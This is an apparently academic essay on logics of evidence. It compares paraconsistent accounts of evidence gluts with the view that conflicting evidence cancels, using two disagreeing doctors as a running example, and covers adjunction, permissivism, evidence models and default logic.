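Suspension is best only if *f* is greater than *t*. If they are equal, all three responses tie, and if *t* is greater, accepting both is best. (Also accepting the single statement "A and not-A" adds a second falsehood and lowers the value to *t* − 2*f*.) The argument therefore also needs the premise that error is worse than ignorance. Most people would grant this about a diagnosis, but it does not follow from having the two aims.

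That premise also matters when the evidence is unequal. If accepting a falsehood is three times as bad as accepting a truth is good, accepting A has a positive expected value only if A is more than 75% probable. A patient whose evidence makes infection 55% probable should therefore suspend judgment, even though the total evidence favours infection. So even on Lo Guercio and Szmuc's account of what belief is for, evidence can support a claim without making it rational to accept it.

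### Uniqueness and Extreme Permissivism

The second argument uses two terms from the debate about how much freedom evidence leaves to a rational person. According to the Uniqueness thesis, any total body of evidence makes exactly one attitude towards a given claim rational, and that attitude is the same for everyone with that evidence. The possible attitudes are usually belief, disbelief and suspension of judgment. Permissivism is the view that some bodies of evidence allow more than one attitude. Extreme Permissivism is the view that a single body of evidence can make it rational either to accept A or to accept not-A. The name comes from Roger White's 2005 paper *Epistemic Permissiveness*.

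Moderate permissivists hold that which answer the evidence supports depends on something besides the evidence. Lo Guercio and Szmuc cite Miriam Schoenfield, who holds that the same evidence can support A by one epistemic standard and not-A by another, and Thomas Kelly, who holds that people who give priority to different epistemic goals can rationally disagree. Subjective Bayesians likewise let people start from different probabilities. All of them can deny that the evidence supports both answers for one person with one set of standards. Carnielli and Rodrigues do not mention standards, and they treat evidence as objective, so this option does not fit their view well.

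One could also deny Uniqueness by claiming that on some evidence no attitude is rational, not even suspension. *Nothing on my mind* (2019) discusses a weakened form of Uniqueness that allows for such cases, and advises defenders of Uniqueness not to adopt it. Cancellation does not need the weakened form, because Lo Guercio and Szmuc think that balanced evidence positively supports suspending judgment.

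### From the rules of BLE to Extreme Permissivism

Extreme Permissivism is about a single body of evidence, whereas the patient has one doctor's report for A and another's for not-A. Lo Guercio and Szmuc therefore have to show that the pooled reports support both some statement and its negation. They derive this as follows.

1. The first report supports A and the second supports not-A.
2. Together the reports support "A and not-A", because in BLE evidence for each part of an "and" statement adds up to evidence for the whole.
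3. The first report supports "not (A and not-A)". It is evidence against not-A, and evidence against one part of an "and" statement is evidence against the whole.
4. The second report also supports "not (A and not-A)", because it is evidence against A.
5. If two pieces of evidence each support a statement, they support it together. So the pooled reports support "not (A and not-A)".
6. The pooled reports therefore support "A and not-A" and also support its negation.
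7. It is rational to accept whatever one's evidence supports. It is therefore rational to accept "A and not-A", and also rational to accept its negation.

Lo Guercio and Szmuc explain that even if the pooled reports support "A and not-A", it doesn't follow that they support A and also support not-A. In BLE, evidence for an "and" statement only has to *contain* evidence for each part, so one report may be the evidence for A and the other the evidence for not-A.

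The fifth step rests on a principle that they add to BLE. They argue that if the principle were false, new evidence for a claim could oblige us to become less confident in it, which they consider clearly irrational. But this can be rational. Suppose a laboratory has a separate test for each of two strains of an infection, and nobody ever has both strains. A positive result on either test is good evidence of infection, but positive results on both tests from one sample suggest that the sample is contaminated. So the principle does not always hold. They also reach the fifth step in a second way, by combining the third and fourth steps into "C and C" and reducing this to C, on the ground that we can use the same evidence as often as we like.

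Neither route matters much in this case. Carnielli and Rodrigues reject true contradictions, so they already agree that "not (A and not-A)" is true whatever the doctors report.

The second step is more open to dispute because it joins the two verdicts into one statement. Bezerra (2024), in *Paraconsistency, Evidence and Semantic Incompleteness*, suggests allowing "A and B" to follow from A and B only when there is conclusive evidence for both. Since there is never conclusive evidence for both A and not-A, this restriction would stop the derivation there. It would not answer the argument from defeat, which never joins the two verdicts.

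### The charge of arbitrariness

Lo Guercio and Szmuc reject Extreme Permissivism with an argument adapted from White. Suppose the patient knows that the total evidence makes it equally rational to accept "I am infected" or "I am not infected". A patient who accepts one answer then knows that switching to the other would be just as rational, so studying the evidence gives no better chance of reaching the truth than tossing a coin. White makes the same point with a belief-changing pill. As *Nothing on my mind* describes the case, taking the pill to get the opposite belief would be no less rational than arriving at that belief in the ordinary way.

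This is a good objection to a patient who believes one doctor and ignores the other. If the patient thinks the two are equally reliable, there is no reason to believe one rather than the other. Luis Rosa has argued that two attitudes can both be fully rational even if the choice between them is arbitrary, and Anantharaman replies to him in *Defending the Uniqueness Thesis* (2015). Rosa's examples concern people who cannot draw some inference, so they do not help the patient, who understands both reports.

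A defender of gluts, however, accepts both A and not-A. Lo Guercio and Szmuc consider the reply that this is the only response that is not arbitrary, because it treats equal evidence equally. They answer that Carnielli and Rodrigues are still committed to saying that accepting only one is rational. But this does not follow from the derivation. Even if it is rational to accept A and rational to accept not-A, it might be irrational to accept one without the other. Lo Guercio and Szmuc later say that a person who is rational at a given moment must accept what the evidence supports at that moment, and nothing else. By that standard, someone whose evidence supported both answers would have to accept both.

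The charge also fits the derivation badly. It concerns A and not-A, which are equally likely to be true, but the seventh step concerns the conjunction "A and not-A" and its negation. For anyone who rejects true contradictions, the choice between those isn't arbitrary, because the conjunction is certainly false and its negation certainly true. The seventh step is worse than arbitrary because it makes it rational to accept a statement the patient knows to be false.

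Extreme Permissivism is also disputed on grounds unrelated to arbitrariness. *Extreme Permissivism Revisited* (Tokhadze 2022) offers a new version of another of White's arguments, which starts from the principle that if evidence makes it rational for one person to believe a hypothesis, it makes it rational for everyone. On the other side, *Doxastic Permissiveness and the Promise of Truth* examines a case in which defenders of Uniqueness say that an agent must suspend judgment. It argues that the more important truth is to rationality, the harder this requirement is to defend. Much of this debate doesn't bear on Cancellation, which needs only the claim that equally strong evidence on both sides calls for suspension. Someone could accept that claim while allowing other evidence to be permissive.

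### Evidence without rational acceptance

Rodrigues and Carnielli replied in 2022 that having evidence for a claim does not imply that it is rational to accept it, which amounts to rejecting the seventh step. In a passage of the reply quoted in *What do ‘evidence’ and ‘truth’ mean in the logics of evidence* (Rodrigues 2023), they complain that their critics' reading of "evidence" is biased because it assumes that evidence must justify an attitude such as belief. They wanted only a formal system for evidence that may be positive or negative, conclusive or not. Rodrigues adds that they are trying to formalize *a* notion of evidence that philosophers and ordinary speakers use, not *the* notion.

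This reply defeats the derivation. The pooled reports still support both "A and not-A" and its negation in BLE's sense of evidence, but nothing follows about what the patient may rationally accept. The reply also makes BLE compatible with the advice to suspend judgment. A patient can suspend judgment about the infection while a hospital computer uses BLE to work out what follows from each report.

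This creates a difficulty, however, because Grandinetti and Rodrigues still explain evidence as reasons for believing or accepting a claim. A reason for believing something normally counts in favour of believing it. If the second doctor's verdict counts in favour of believing that there is no infection, it must bear on what the patient should believe, and we can repeat the argument from defeat. If it doesn't, we need another account of why the verdict is evidence and a random sentence in the medical record is not.

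Rodrigues and Coniglio (2026), in *Positive, Negative, and Reliable Information in a First-Order Logic of Evidence*, avoid the problem by speaking of information, which they take to be meaningful data that may be false. On their reading, an argument is valid when the premises already contain the information in the conclusion. Someone can hold contradictory information of this kind, and defenders of cancellation need not object. But information in this sense does not answer the patient's question of how much the two verdicts together support each diagnosis.

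The reply therefore removes the disagreement about rational acceptance but leaves the one about whether a reason still supports its conclusion when equal evidence opposes it. Lo Guercio and Szmuc say the two pieces of evidence "neutralize" themselves, which could mean either that the evidence is gone or that it remains but can't justify anything.

### The discredited doctor

To separate these two readings, suppose that the patient hears both verdicts and suspends judgment. The next day the hospital calls to say that the second doctor was looking at another patient's chart. Although no one has examined the patient again, it is now reasonable for the patient to believe they have the infection.

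The hospital's call is not itself evidence of infection, as a comparison of three patients shows.

| What the patient has to go on | Before the call | After the call |
|---|---|---|
| Both doctors' verdicts | Suspends judgment | Believes there is an infection |
| Only the second doctor's verdict | Believes there is no infection | Suspends judgment |
| No verdict | Suspends judgment | Suspends judgment |

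The call undercuts the second verdict in the first two rows, but only the patient who has also seen the first doctor ends up believing there is an infection, so the first verdict must make the difference. If the conflict had destroyed it as evidence, the patient would need to go back to the first doctor and ask again. A verdict therefore can't justify belief while it is equally opposed, but it remains available as evidence. In Pollock's swan example, Simon's remark about Herbert likewise makes the earlier sightings of white swans count again.

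A third opinion would be a poor test of whether opposed verdicts cancel. Suppose a third doctor, as reliable as the first two and independent of them, finds an infection. If the first two verdicts no longer count as evidence, the patient has one verdict for infection and none against. If they still count, the patient has two for and one against. Either way, the verdicts for infection outnumber those against by one, so the patient may well reach the same belief. To find out whether the first verdict still counts, we have to remove the one that opposes it.

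A defender of cancellation can accept all this. On one natural version of the view, support is a relation between the *total* evidence and a claim. Before the call, the patient had two opposed verdicts, which together supported neither answer. The call added a report that one of them was worthless, and this larger total supports infection. The first total need not have supported A, though the patient must remember both verdicts and who gave them. The test therefore doesn't prove that the patient had an evidence glut. It does rule out the crude form of cancellation on which a balanced conflict is the same as having no evidence, because the first and third patients in the table have the same attitude before the call but respond differently to the same news.

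This gives a hospital a reason to record the conflict even if every doctor there thinks opposed evidence cancels. In Belnap's terms, the computer should store B rather than N.

However, the logics of evidence don't easily account for what happens the next day. Nothing is ever removed from the database models that Rodrigues describes, so the second verdict and the conflict both remain after the hospital's call.

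His definition of evidence pairs A with its supposed justification, so if a database stored the whole pair, someone could look up every conclusion that rested on the wrong chart and withdraw it. But a formula of LETJ contains only A, so the rules do not show which conclusions depended on which doctor.

### Keeping both claims in play

Carnielli and Rodrigues argue that scientists already reason from contradictory claims, as physicists did before special relativity. This might look irrational if balanced evidence calls for suspending judgment.

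Lo Guercio and Szmuc defend the scientists by distinguishing two kinds of rationality. *Synchronic* rationality is about what a person's evidence supports at a given moment. *Diachronic* rationality is about forming rational beliefs in the long term. They think accepting a contradictory pair is never synchronically rational, but can be diachronically rational if accepting both claims for a while helps an inquiry. A scientist might accept a poorly supported claim because no better explanation is available, because more evidence is likely to turn up, or because an experiment would be easy to design. With two conflicting theories, scientists can work out what each implies and look for an observation that decides between them.

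They think this also explains why scientists work so hard to remove contradictions. If the evidence supported the contradiction, they say, it would be hard to see why anyone would want to remove it. But Carnielli and Rodrigues also treat a contradiction as a sign that something needs fixing, so the practice fits both views.

The weakest part of the proposal is the claim that suspending judgment would mean suspending the investigation. The patient who cannot decide between the two doctors has an excellent reason to ask for another test, because the question is still open. Scientists can also explore a theory without accepting it. They can *suppose* that it is true and derive a prediction, then do the same for its rival. People who disagree about which theory to accept, or who accept neither, can still agree about what each predicts.

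Lo Guercio and Szmuc also say that to avoid disaster we need only note that the scientists' acceptance is rational in the diachronic sense. But this doesn't block explosion, which doesn't depend on why a physicist accepts the premises. To block it, the physicist must either keep the two claims in separate lines of reasoning or use a paraconsistent logic. Lo Guercio and Szmuc write about seeing where each claim leads, which suggests separate lines of reasoning, and classical logic is enough for that.

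The proposal also doesn't cover some contradictions. A scientist keeps both claims for the sake of future discoveries, but a hospital may have contradictory entries about a patient who has moved away and whom nobody intends to examine again. No inquiry gives anyone a reason to accept both entries. A computer that answers questions from the hospital's records still has to avoid inferring from those entries that the patient has a broken leg.

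The 2022 reply has an advantage on this point, since a computer can merely admit the contradiction in an abandoned record. The two accounts are similar for an active inquiry, because each lets a scientist use both claims without believing both. Lo Guercio and Szmuc still call the scientist's attitude rational acceptance, with its justification in the future, whereas Rodrigues denies that it is.

### Contradictions that erase their own content

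Philosophers also use "cancel" for an idea about the meaning of contradictory statements, not the strength of evidence. In *Introduction to Logical Theory* (1952), P. F. Strawson compared contradicting oneself to writing something down and then erasing it. A doctor who says "you are infected, and you are not infected" has told the patient nothing. Richard and Valerie Routley later described a similar account of negation, on which not-A cancels the content of A. On this account a contradiction has no content, so nothing follows from it. Even A doesn't follow from "A and not-A", although it does in classical logic and in BLE.

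This does not help Lo Guercio and Szmuc. Their argument from defeat requires both verdicts to keep their content, because the second verdict counts against the first only if it means that the patient is *not* infected. The argument also requires the evidence to be equally strong. But a statement's strength as evidence does not affect whether it erases another's content, so a student's "not infected" would erase a specialist's "infected" just as fully as another specialist's would. And if the first verdict had lost its content, discrediting the second doctor could not make it reasonable to believe that the patient is infected.

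Strawson's comparison is more convincing when one speaker contradicts himself than when two speakers disagree. A doctor who asserts both A and not-A at once has made no usable report. When two doctors disagree, each has made a clear report, and the patient has learned that reliable doctors can disagree about this case. *Negation as Cancellation, Connexive Logic, and qLPm* (Heinrich Wansing and Daniel Skurt, 2018) criticises the cancellation account of negation and shows that a logic can prevent inferences from contradictions without adopting that account.

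Marcello D'Agostino's work on the information that people can actually use comes closer to the patient's situation. In a passage that Bezerra quotes, D'Agostino treats having both the information that A is true and the information that A is false as equivalent to having no definite information about A. He nevertheless keeps explosion because, on his account, no one can actually possess both pieces of information, so its premises never hold while its conclusion fails. This account may fairly describe someone who needs an answer now. But a hospital that kept its records this way would store the two doctors' reports as if no one had examined the patient, so it could not return to the first verdict when it discovered the mix-up with the charts.

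## Whether evidence for each side is evidence for both together

Under BLE's rule for "and", a patient who has evidence of infection from one doctor and evidence against it from another also has evidence for a single statement, "I am infected and I am not infected". Logicians use the name *adjunction* for the rule that leads from A and B separately to the statement "A and B". With E for "there is evidence that", the step here goes from

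E(A) and E(not-A)

to

E(A and not-A).

Defenders of gluts and of cancellation can both accept the first line. The second line says that a contradiction has evidence in its favour. Lo Guercio and Szmuc needed this step to derive Extreme Permissivism, and it also matters to anyone who wants to keep classical logic. Suppose evidence for a statement is also evidence for whatever follows from that statement alone. In classical logic, a broken leg does not follow from A alone or from not-A alone, but does follow from "A and not-A". To avoid explosion, we can change what follows from a contradiction, as Carnielli and Rodrigues do, or refuse to join the two verdicts.

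### The folder argument

Carnielli and Rodrigues use an example to defend the step from evidence for each side to evidence for both. One document is non-conclusive evidence for A, and a document from another source is non-conclusive evidence for not-A. Anyone can put both in a folder or merge them into one electronic file, and in their view the two documents together are evidence for "A and not-A". They add that this evidence indicates only that something is wrong and needs further investigation.

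The difficulty lies in the word "together". It can mean that the folder contains evidence for each claim, or that its contents support the joint claim. Melvin Fitting asks what the word means in *Paraconsistent Logic, Evidence, and Justification*, and his justification logic, which has a name for each reason, helps to separate the two meanings. Write s:A for "s is a reason for A". Let s be the first doctor's report and t the second's, so that s:A and t:not-A. The logic has two main ways to combine reasons:

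- s + t puts two reasons side by side. It is a reason for anything that s or t is a reason for.
- s · t applies one reason to another. If s is a reason for "if A then B" and t is a reason for A, then s · t is a reason for B.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Dynamic Epistemic Logic* likewise describes + as grouping pieces of evidence and · as one step of logical derivation.

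The folder is s + t, which is a reason for A and also a reason for not-A, but + alone never produces a reason for "A and not-A". To get one, we need · and a reason k for the logical truth "if A, then if not-A, then A and not-A". Then k · s is a reason for "if not-A, then A and not-A", and (k · s) · t is a reason for "A and not-A". So adjunction holds in Fitting's logic too, but it takes two inferences, each of which uses one doctor's verdict as a premise even though the other doctor's verdict contradicts it. A defender of cancellation will object to those inferences regardless of what the folder contains.

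The same method has a bad consequence if "not" has its classical meaning. "If A, then if not-A, then the leg is broken" is also a classical logical truth, and two inferences from it give a reason to believe that the leg is broken. Fitting instead represents BLE with Nelson's negation, which does not have this consequence.

The folder argument also doesn't make clear what the joint claim is for. If a contradiction only shows that something needs fixing, the two separate verdicts already show that. The best reason for adjunction comes from claims that do not conflict. If one laboratory reports that a patient has blood group O and another reports an allergy to penicillin, a surgeon must be able to use both facts in one argument. Anyone who gives up adjunction has to explain how the surgeon may still combine the two reports.

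### Arenhart's counterexamples

Arenhart argues that adjunction fails for evidence in many everyday cases. His simplest example is a cylinder that looks like a rectangle from one position and like a circle from another. There is visual evidence for "it is a rectangle" and for "it is a circle", but none for "it is a rectangle and a circle".

A more careful observer would say that the outline is rectangular from the side and circular from the end. Those claims are compatible, and together they are a good reason to believe that the object is a cylinder. But the conflict in the example need not come from a careless description, because defeasible evidence often supports a claim that goes beyond what the observer saw. Someone who has seen only the side view may have a good reason to believe that the object is a flat rectangle.

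So the example refutes the principle behind the folder argument, that a reason for A and a separate reason for B together always give a reason for "A and B". It does not refute the weaker principle that if a whole body of evidence supports A and also supports B, then it supports "A and B". The weaker principle does not apply here, because someone who has seen both views no longer has good reason to believe either that the object is a flat rectangle or that it is a flat circle.

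Arenhart's example from quantum mechanics is similar. He says that a double-slit experiment gives evidence that an item is a particle when one slit is open, and evidence that it is a wave when both are open, but no evidence that it is a particle and a wave. If each claim specifies the experimental arrangement, the claims are compatible and physicists assert both. Without that qualification, and with "particle" and "wave" used in their classical senses, each claim excludes the other, and a physicist who knows both results has reason to doubt both descriptions. Arenhart himself says that his point doesn't depend on the strangeness of quantum mechanics.

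His third example is a detective who concludes that there is evidence that the suspect is guilty and not guilty. He says the detective would earn no praise for this, even if all the evidence were in one document. Here there is no viewpoint or arrangement to add, but the detective's conclusion is ambiguous. It may mean that some evidence points to guilt and some to innocence, which is a fair report of an unfinished investigation. If it means that the evidence supports the joint claim, Carnielli and Rodrigues can reply that they would not praise the detective either, but that a useless conclusion can still have evidence behind it.

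In the detective's file, a fingerprint makes guilt more probable and an alibi makes innocence more probable, but no item or combination of items raises the probability of "guilty and not guilty" above zero. If evidence for a claim has to make it more probable, the detective has no evidence for the contradiction.

Arenhart anticipates the reply that observations are not themselves the evidence. Carnielli and Rodrigues define evidence as a proposition with a justification, so evidence for "A and B" would consist of two propositions and their two justifications. Arenhart finds it mysterious how the justifications would combine. Agudelo-Agudelo and Carnielli give a formal answer in *A Formalisation of Constructive Evidence-Based Reasoning*. They use terms from the lambda calculus (a notation for functions) to represent procedures that construct evidence for a compound statement from evidence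 for its parts. This defines exactly how the justifications combine. But a procedure that could pair any two justifications would also pair the two views of the cylinder, so we would still need to know when the pair is a reason to believe anything.

### Evidence for what cannot be true

Arenhart also argues more generally, from the premise that evidence for a claim is evidence that the claim is true. Carnielli and Rodrigues accept a classical account of truth, on which "A and not-A" is never true, so he concludes that nothing could be evidence for it. He thinks they confuse conflicting evidence about one proposition with evidence that two conflicting propositions are both true.

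As it stands, the argument proves too much, because there can be evidence for things that could not possibly be true. A reliable mathematician's announcement that a large number is prime is evidence that it is, even if the number has an undiscovered factor. The argument is more convincing for an explicit contradiction, which anyone who accepts classical logic can see is false. Arenhart grants that a dialetheist could have evidence for a contradiction, and Carnielli and Rodrigues, who do not claim to have refuted dialetheism, do not entirely rule this out either. But even to someone with an open mind, the two doctors' disagreement would be poor evidence for a contradiction, because a mistake by one doctor explains it much better than a patient who is both infected and not infected.

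The argument applies in reverse to excluded middle. Most fossils give researchers no evidence of a dinosaur's sex, yet they know that the animal was male or not male. Arenhart considers the classical proof of "A or not-A" sufficient evidence for it. LETJ guarantees "A or not-A" only for claims marked ◦, and such a fossil gives no grounds for adding the mark. A researcher using LETJ would therefore have to add "male or not male" as a premise.

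### Whether evidence needs a paraconsistent logic

Arenhart concludes that reasoning about evidence does not require a paraconsistent logic. People isolate conflicting claims, he says, and at best reason from one of them at a time. Hardly anyone reasons from the premise "I have the disease and I do not have it". He also thinks that LETJ has the wrong default. It allows classical reasoning only where evidence is conclusive, which evidence about empirical matters rarely is, whereas in practice people assume consistency and isolate the exceptions.

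One answer open to a defender is that having evidence for a claim does not make accepting that claim rational, as Rodrigues and Carnielli now insist. If so, neither the patient nor the detective has to believe anything contradictory.

A defender can also read the contradiction as a statement about the record. Santos (2020), in *A Four-Valued Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, describes Anne, who hears on one television channel that it will rain in Groningen tonight and on another that it will not. In his logic, g means that there is evidence for rain and not-g that there is evidence against it. The formula "Anne knows that g and not-g" therefore means only that Anne knows there is information on both sides. Adjunction is harmless on this reading, but its conclusion only restates E(A) and E(not-A). The folder argument then adds nothing to those premises, and nothing supports the claim that it will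 both rain and not rain.

The best answer is that people can quarantine a conflict only if they have found it. Arenhart concedes that people may sometimes reason with inconsistent information, and denies only that they reason from explicit contradictions. But if a computer draws conclusions from records that contain an unnoticed conflict, without inferring that everyone has a broken leg, its logic is paraconsistent by definition, even if it never joins A and not-A. Arenhart's arguments are good reasons to reject E(A and not-A) in the doctors' case, but they do not show that we can reason from E(A) and E(not-A) without a paraconsistent logic.

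### A lottery

High probability gives another reason to doubt adjunction, and this one requires no conflict between sources. Suppose that evidence supports a claim when it makes the claim at least 95% probable. A fair lottery has 100 tickets and exactly one winner. The probability that any given ticket will lose is 99%, so the evidence supports "ticket 1 will lose", "ticket 2 will lose" and so on through all 100 tickets. But the probability falls as we join the claims:

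| Joint claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| Ticket 1 will lose | 99% |
| Tickets 1 to 5 will all lose | 95% |
| Tickets 1 to 6 will all lose | 94% |
| Tickets 1 to 50 will all lose | 50% |
| All 100 tickets will lose | 0% |

The evidence supports each of the 100 claims, but it also guarantees that one of them is false. Raising the threshold for support does not avoid the problem, because a larger lottery would meet the higher threshold. The lottery therefore counts against even the weaker principle that the cylinder example did not refute, since a single body of evidence supports each claim separately but not all of them together.

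However, the lottery is not an evidence glut of the doctors' kind. The probabilities of A and not-A add up to 100%, so the same evidence cannot make both 95% probable. The arithmetic also explains why adjunction usually seems safe. If two claims are each 99% probable, there is at most a 2% chance that either is false, so their conjunction is at least 98% probable. The surgeon therefore adds little risk of error by combining the blood group with the allergy, but the risk can be large for someone who combines a hundred such claims. If the claims are independent, the probability that all are true is only about 37%.

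Arenhart objects that modus ponens (the step from A and "if A then B" to B) fails in the probabilistic version of the logics of evidence for claims without conclusive evidence, although people use it all the time. But any fixed threshold below certainty has this effect. If A and "if A then B" are each 95% probable, B may be only 90% probable.

### Keeping the two sides apart

These difficulties suggest a middle position, a glut without adjunction. The evidence supports A and it supports not-A, but we may not infer "A and not-A". The Polish logician Stanisław Jaśkowski worked out an early system of this kind in 1948, now known as *discussive logic*. It treats a body of claims as a discussion among participants who are each consistent and reason classically. A claim holds if at least one participant would assert it. When the two doctors disagree, A holds and not-A holds, but "A and not-A" does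 not, because neither doctor would assert it. Nor does "the leg is broken" hold, because neither doctor's claims imply it.

The restriction also affects claims that don't conflict. If one participant knows only the patient's blood group and another only the allergy, no one asserts both, so the surgeon's premise is missing. Similarly, if one doctor says the patient is infected and another says an infected patient's family needs testing, neither may be able to conclude that the family needs testing. Jaśkowski introduced a special conditional to recover the second kind of inference. A more general solution is to join claims whenever they are consistent.

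### Evidence models

*Dynamic Logics of Evidence-Based Belief* (van Benthem and Pacuit 2011) takes this approach. It starts with a set of possible worlds, one of which is the actual one. A piece of evidence is the set of worlds in which that evidence is right. Evidence may be misleading, so the set need not contain the actual world, but it must contain at least one world because no single piece of evidence is contradictory. The set of all worlds also counts as a trivial piece of evidence. Two definitions then separate evidence from belief.

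- There is evidence for a claim if the claim is true in every world of some piece of evidence.
- To find out what the person believes, collect the pieces of evidence into combinations that have at least one world in common, and make each combination as large as possible. The person believes a claim if it is true in every world that remains open in every such combination.

For the patient, two worlds are enough: w, in which the patient is infected, and v, in which the patient is not. The first doctor's verdict is {w} and the second doctor's is {v}. They have no world in common, so they cannot belong to the same combination. The four evidential situations then look like this:

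| Doctors heard | Largest consistent combinations | Worlds left open | Belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | {w, v} | w and v | None about infection |
| First only | {w} with {w, v} | w | Infected |
| Second only | {v} with {w, v} | v | Not infected |
| Both | {w} with {w, v}; {v} with {w, v} | w in one, v in the other | None about infection |

In the last row there is evidence for A and evidence for not-A, but none for "A and not-A", because every piece of evidence contains at least one world and a contradiction is true in no world. The patient believes neither A nor not-A, since A is false in v and not-A is false in w. The model therefore combines a glut in the evidence with suspension of judgment in belief, while keeping classical logic in every world.

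It also distinguishes conflict from ignorance, although the patient has the same beliefs in both cases. In *Evidence and plausibility in neighborhood structures*, van Benthem, Fernández-Duque and Pacuit (2013) derive an order of plausibility from the evidence. One world is at least as plausible as another if it belongs to every piece of evidence that contains the other. Before the patient has heard from either doctor, w and v are equally plausible. After both verdicts they are incomparable, because each belongs to a piece of evidence that excludes the other. If the hospital then discredits the second verdict, we delete {v}. Only the combination with {w} remains, so the patient believes there is an infection.

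If a reliable test also finds that the patient is allergic to penicillin, the model needs four worlds, since the patient may or may not be infected and may or may not be allergic. The allergy test is consistent with either doctor's verdict, so it belongs to both combinations. In one the patient is infected and allergic, and in the other allergic but not infected. The patient therefore believes there is an allergy and suspends judgment only about the infection. The surgeon can join the claims about the allergy and the blood group in the same way. Adjunction holds for belief in these models, but not for evidence, even when the claims are compatible. There is no single piece of evidence for "infected and allergic", and van Benthem and Pacuit remark that an agent must do work to aggregate evidence.

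Combining pieces of evidence can even produce a belief that no single piece supports. Van Benthem, Fernández-Duque and Pacuit give an example with this structure in *Evidence Logic*. Suppose one test shows that a rash comes from an infection or an allergy, and another shows that it comes from an infection or a poison. If only one of the three can be the cause, the tests together leave only an infection, though neither test alone is evidence for it.

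One could require adjunction for evidence in these models, but then any two pieces of evidence would need to have a world in common. Conflicting verdicts would be impossible, and according to van Benthem and Pacuit, the models would reduce to ordinary ones, which record which worlds are open but not where the information came from.

### The limits of consistent combinations

In an evidence model, the patient suspends judgment because the verdicts are inconsistent, regardless of their strength. A specialist's verdict counts for no more than a student's. Five independent verdicts of "not infected" count for no more than one, because they are all the same set of worlds and a collection contains each set only once. Van Benthem and Pacuit say that one could add sources and the agent's trust in them, but they do not do so.

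In these models, the agent is also very cautious about lotteries. Suppose a lottery has 100 tickets and exactly one winner, and for each ticket there is a piece of evidence that it will lose. Any 99 of these pieces are consistent and together imply that the remaining ticket wins. The 100 largest consistent combinations therefore each imply a different winner, so the agent does not believe of any ticket that it will lose, although each has a 99% probability of losing.

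With infinitely many worlds, the agent can again have contradictory beliefs. Suppose the worlds are the whole numbers and there is evidence that the true number is at least 1, at least 2, at least 3, and so on. Any finite selection of this evidence is consistent, so the definition puts all of it in one combination. But no whole number satisfies all of it, so no worlds remain. Every claim then counts as true in all remaining worlds, and the agent believes everything. *Argument-based Belief in Topological Structures* (2017) discusses a topological repair under which beliefs are always consistent. The original definition is enough for a patient with finitely many medical reports.

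Roos had already built unequal reliability into a similar method in 1992. *A logic for reasoning with inconsistent knowledge* (Roos, 2024) reformulates that work. Its method goes through the premises from most to least reliable and keeps each one that is consistent with those already kept. If the ranking leaves the order open, the method tries every order the ranking allows and accepts only the conclusions that follow in all of them. A specialist's verdict therefore overrides a conflicting one from a student, but the patient is still undecided when two equally reliable doctors disagree.

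The result can depend on how someone divides the reports into premises, as a medical version of one of Roos's examples shows. One doctor says that the patient is infected. A more reliable doctor reports "no infection and no allergy", and a still more reliable test finds an allergy. If the second doctor's report is a single premise, the test rules out all of it. Nothing that remains contradicts the first doctor, so the conclusion is that the patient is infected. If "no infection" and "no allergy" are separate premises, the test rules out only "no allergy". "No infection" remains and rules out the first doctor's verdict, so the conclusion is that the patient is not infected. In classical logic, the joint report and the two separate ones have the same content, so whoever keeps the record has to decide whether a mistake in one part of a report is a reason to distrust the rest.

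## What follows from default rules that conflict

Much evidence supports a claim only through a general rule that allows exceptions. A doctor's report, for example, supports a diagnosis because reliable doctors are normally right. A rule of this kind, such as "birds normally fly", is called a *default rule*. It lets us draw a conclusion unless we have a reason not to. Raymond Reiter published a logic for such rules, *default logic*, in 1980, and he and other artificial intelligence researchers had to decide what follows when two defaults lead to opposite conclusions.

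In some conflicts between default rules, one rule clearly takes priority. Birds normally fly, but penguins are birds that normally don't, and *Defeasible inheritance systems and reactive diagrams* (2008) gives priority to the more specific rule, which is the one about penguins. The Nixon diamond is the standard example of a conflict in which neither rule takes priority. Quakers are normally pacifists, Republicans are normally not pacifists, and Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. Neither group is part of the other, so neither rule is more specific.

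In *A Clash of Intuitions* (1987), Touretzky, Horty and Thomason pointed out that simple search programs mishandle this case. A program that follows the shortest chain of rules either picks an answer arbitrarily or reports that Nixon both is and is not a pacifist.

### Sceptical and credulous reasoning

In default logic, we start with the known facts and apply as many defaults as we consistently can. The resulting set of conclusions is an *extension*. The Nixon diamond has two extensions, one in which Nixon is a pacifist and one in which he is not. Extensions resemble the largest consistent combinations in van Benthem and Pacuit's evidence models, and again we have to decide what to believe when there are several. *Skepticism and floating conclusions* (Horty 2002) compares three policies for deciding.

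| Policy | "Nixon is a pacifist" | "Nixon is not a pacifist" | Both in one statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credulous: pick one extension | Accept one of the two | Accept one of the two | Reject |
| Credulous: accept whatever some extension contains | Accept | Accept | Reject |
| Sceptical: accept only what every extension contains | No conclusion | No conclusion | Reject |

Horty thinks people often pick one coherent point of view, or extension, and that this is sensible. But different people can pick different extensions, so picking one does not determine what follows from the rules.

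If we accept every conclusion that some extension contains, we get a glut without adjunction. Horty calls the result "peculiar" because the conclusions contradict each other and don't include all of their own logical consequences. Putting "there is good reason to believe that" in front of each conclusion removes the contradiction and gives us E(A) and E(not-A) again. Horty objects that this sidesteps the original question of whether to conclude that Nixon is a pacifist. His objection is fair against anyone who answers that question with a list of reasons, but it has less force against Rodrigues and Carnielli, who say that evidence for a claim does not make it rational to accept that claim.

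The sceptical policy corresponds to cancellation. *Defeasible inheritance systems and reactive diagrams* says that the two chains of reasoning about Nixon "neutralize each other", using the same verb as Lo Guercio and Szmuc. *Defeasible Logic Programming* describes a programming language based on arguments, in which the answer to whether Nixon is a pacifist is "undecided".

### Collective defeat

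Pollock reaches the sceptical answer differently. Suppose we are in a windowless room. Jones comes in and says that it is raining, then Smith comes in and says that it is not, and both are reliable. The natural rule that an argument fails if and only if some successful argument defeats it does not settle this case, because we cannot tell whether either argument succeeds until we know whether the other does. The rule does work for the swans, where we can start from Simon's remark about Herbert because nothing challenges it.

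Pollock's solution is to consider every way of labelling the arguments that obeys the simple rule. Here there are two.

| | Jones: "It is raining" | Smith: "It is not raining" |
|---|---|---|
| One labelling | Undefeated | Defeated |
| The other labelling | Defeated | Undefeated |

An argument is undefeated overall only if it is undefeated in every labelling. Neither argument meets this condition, so we should not form a belief about the rain. Pollock calls this *collective defeat*. It explains how two opposed verdicts can defeat each other at the same time, since an argument that is defeated overall can still keep its rival from succeeding.

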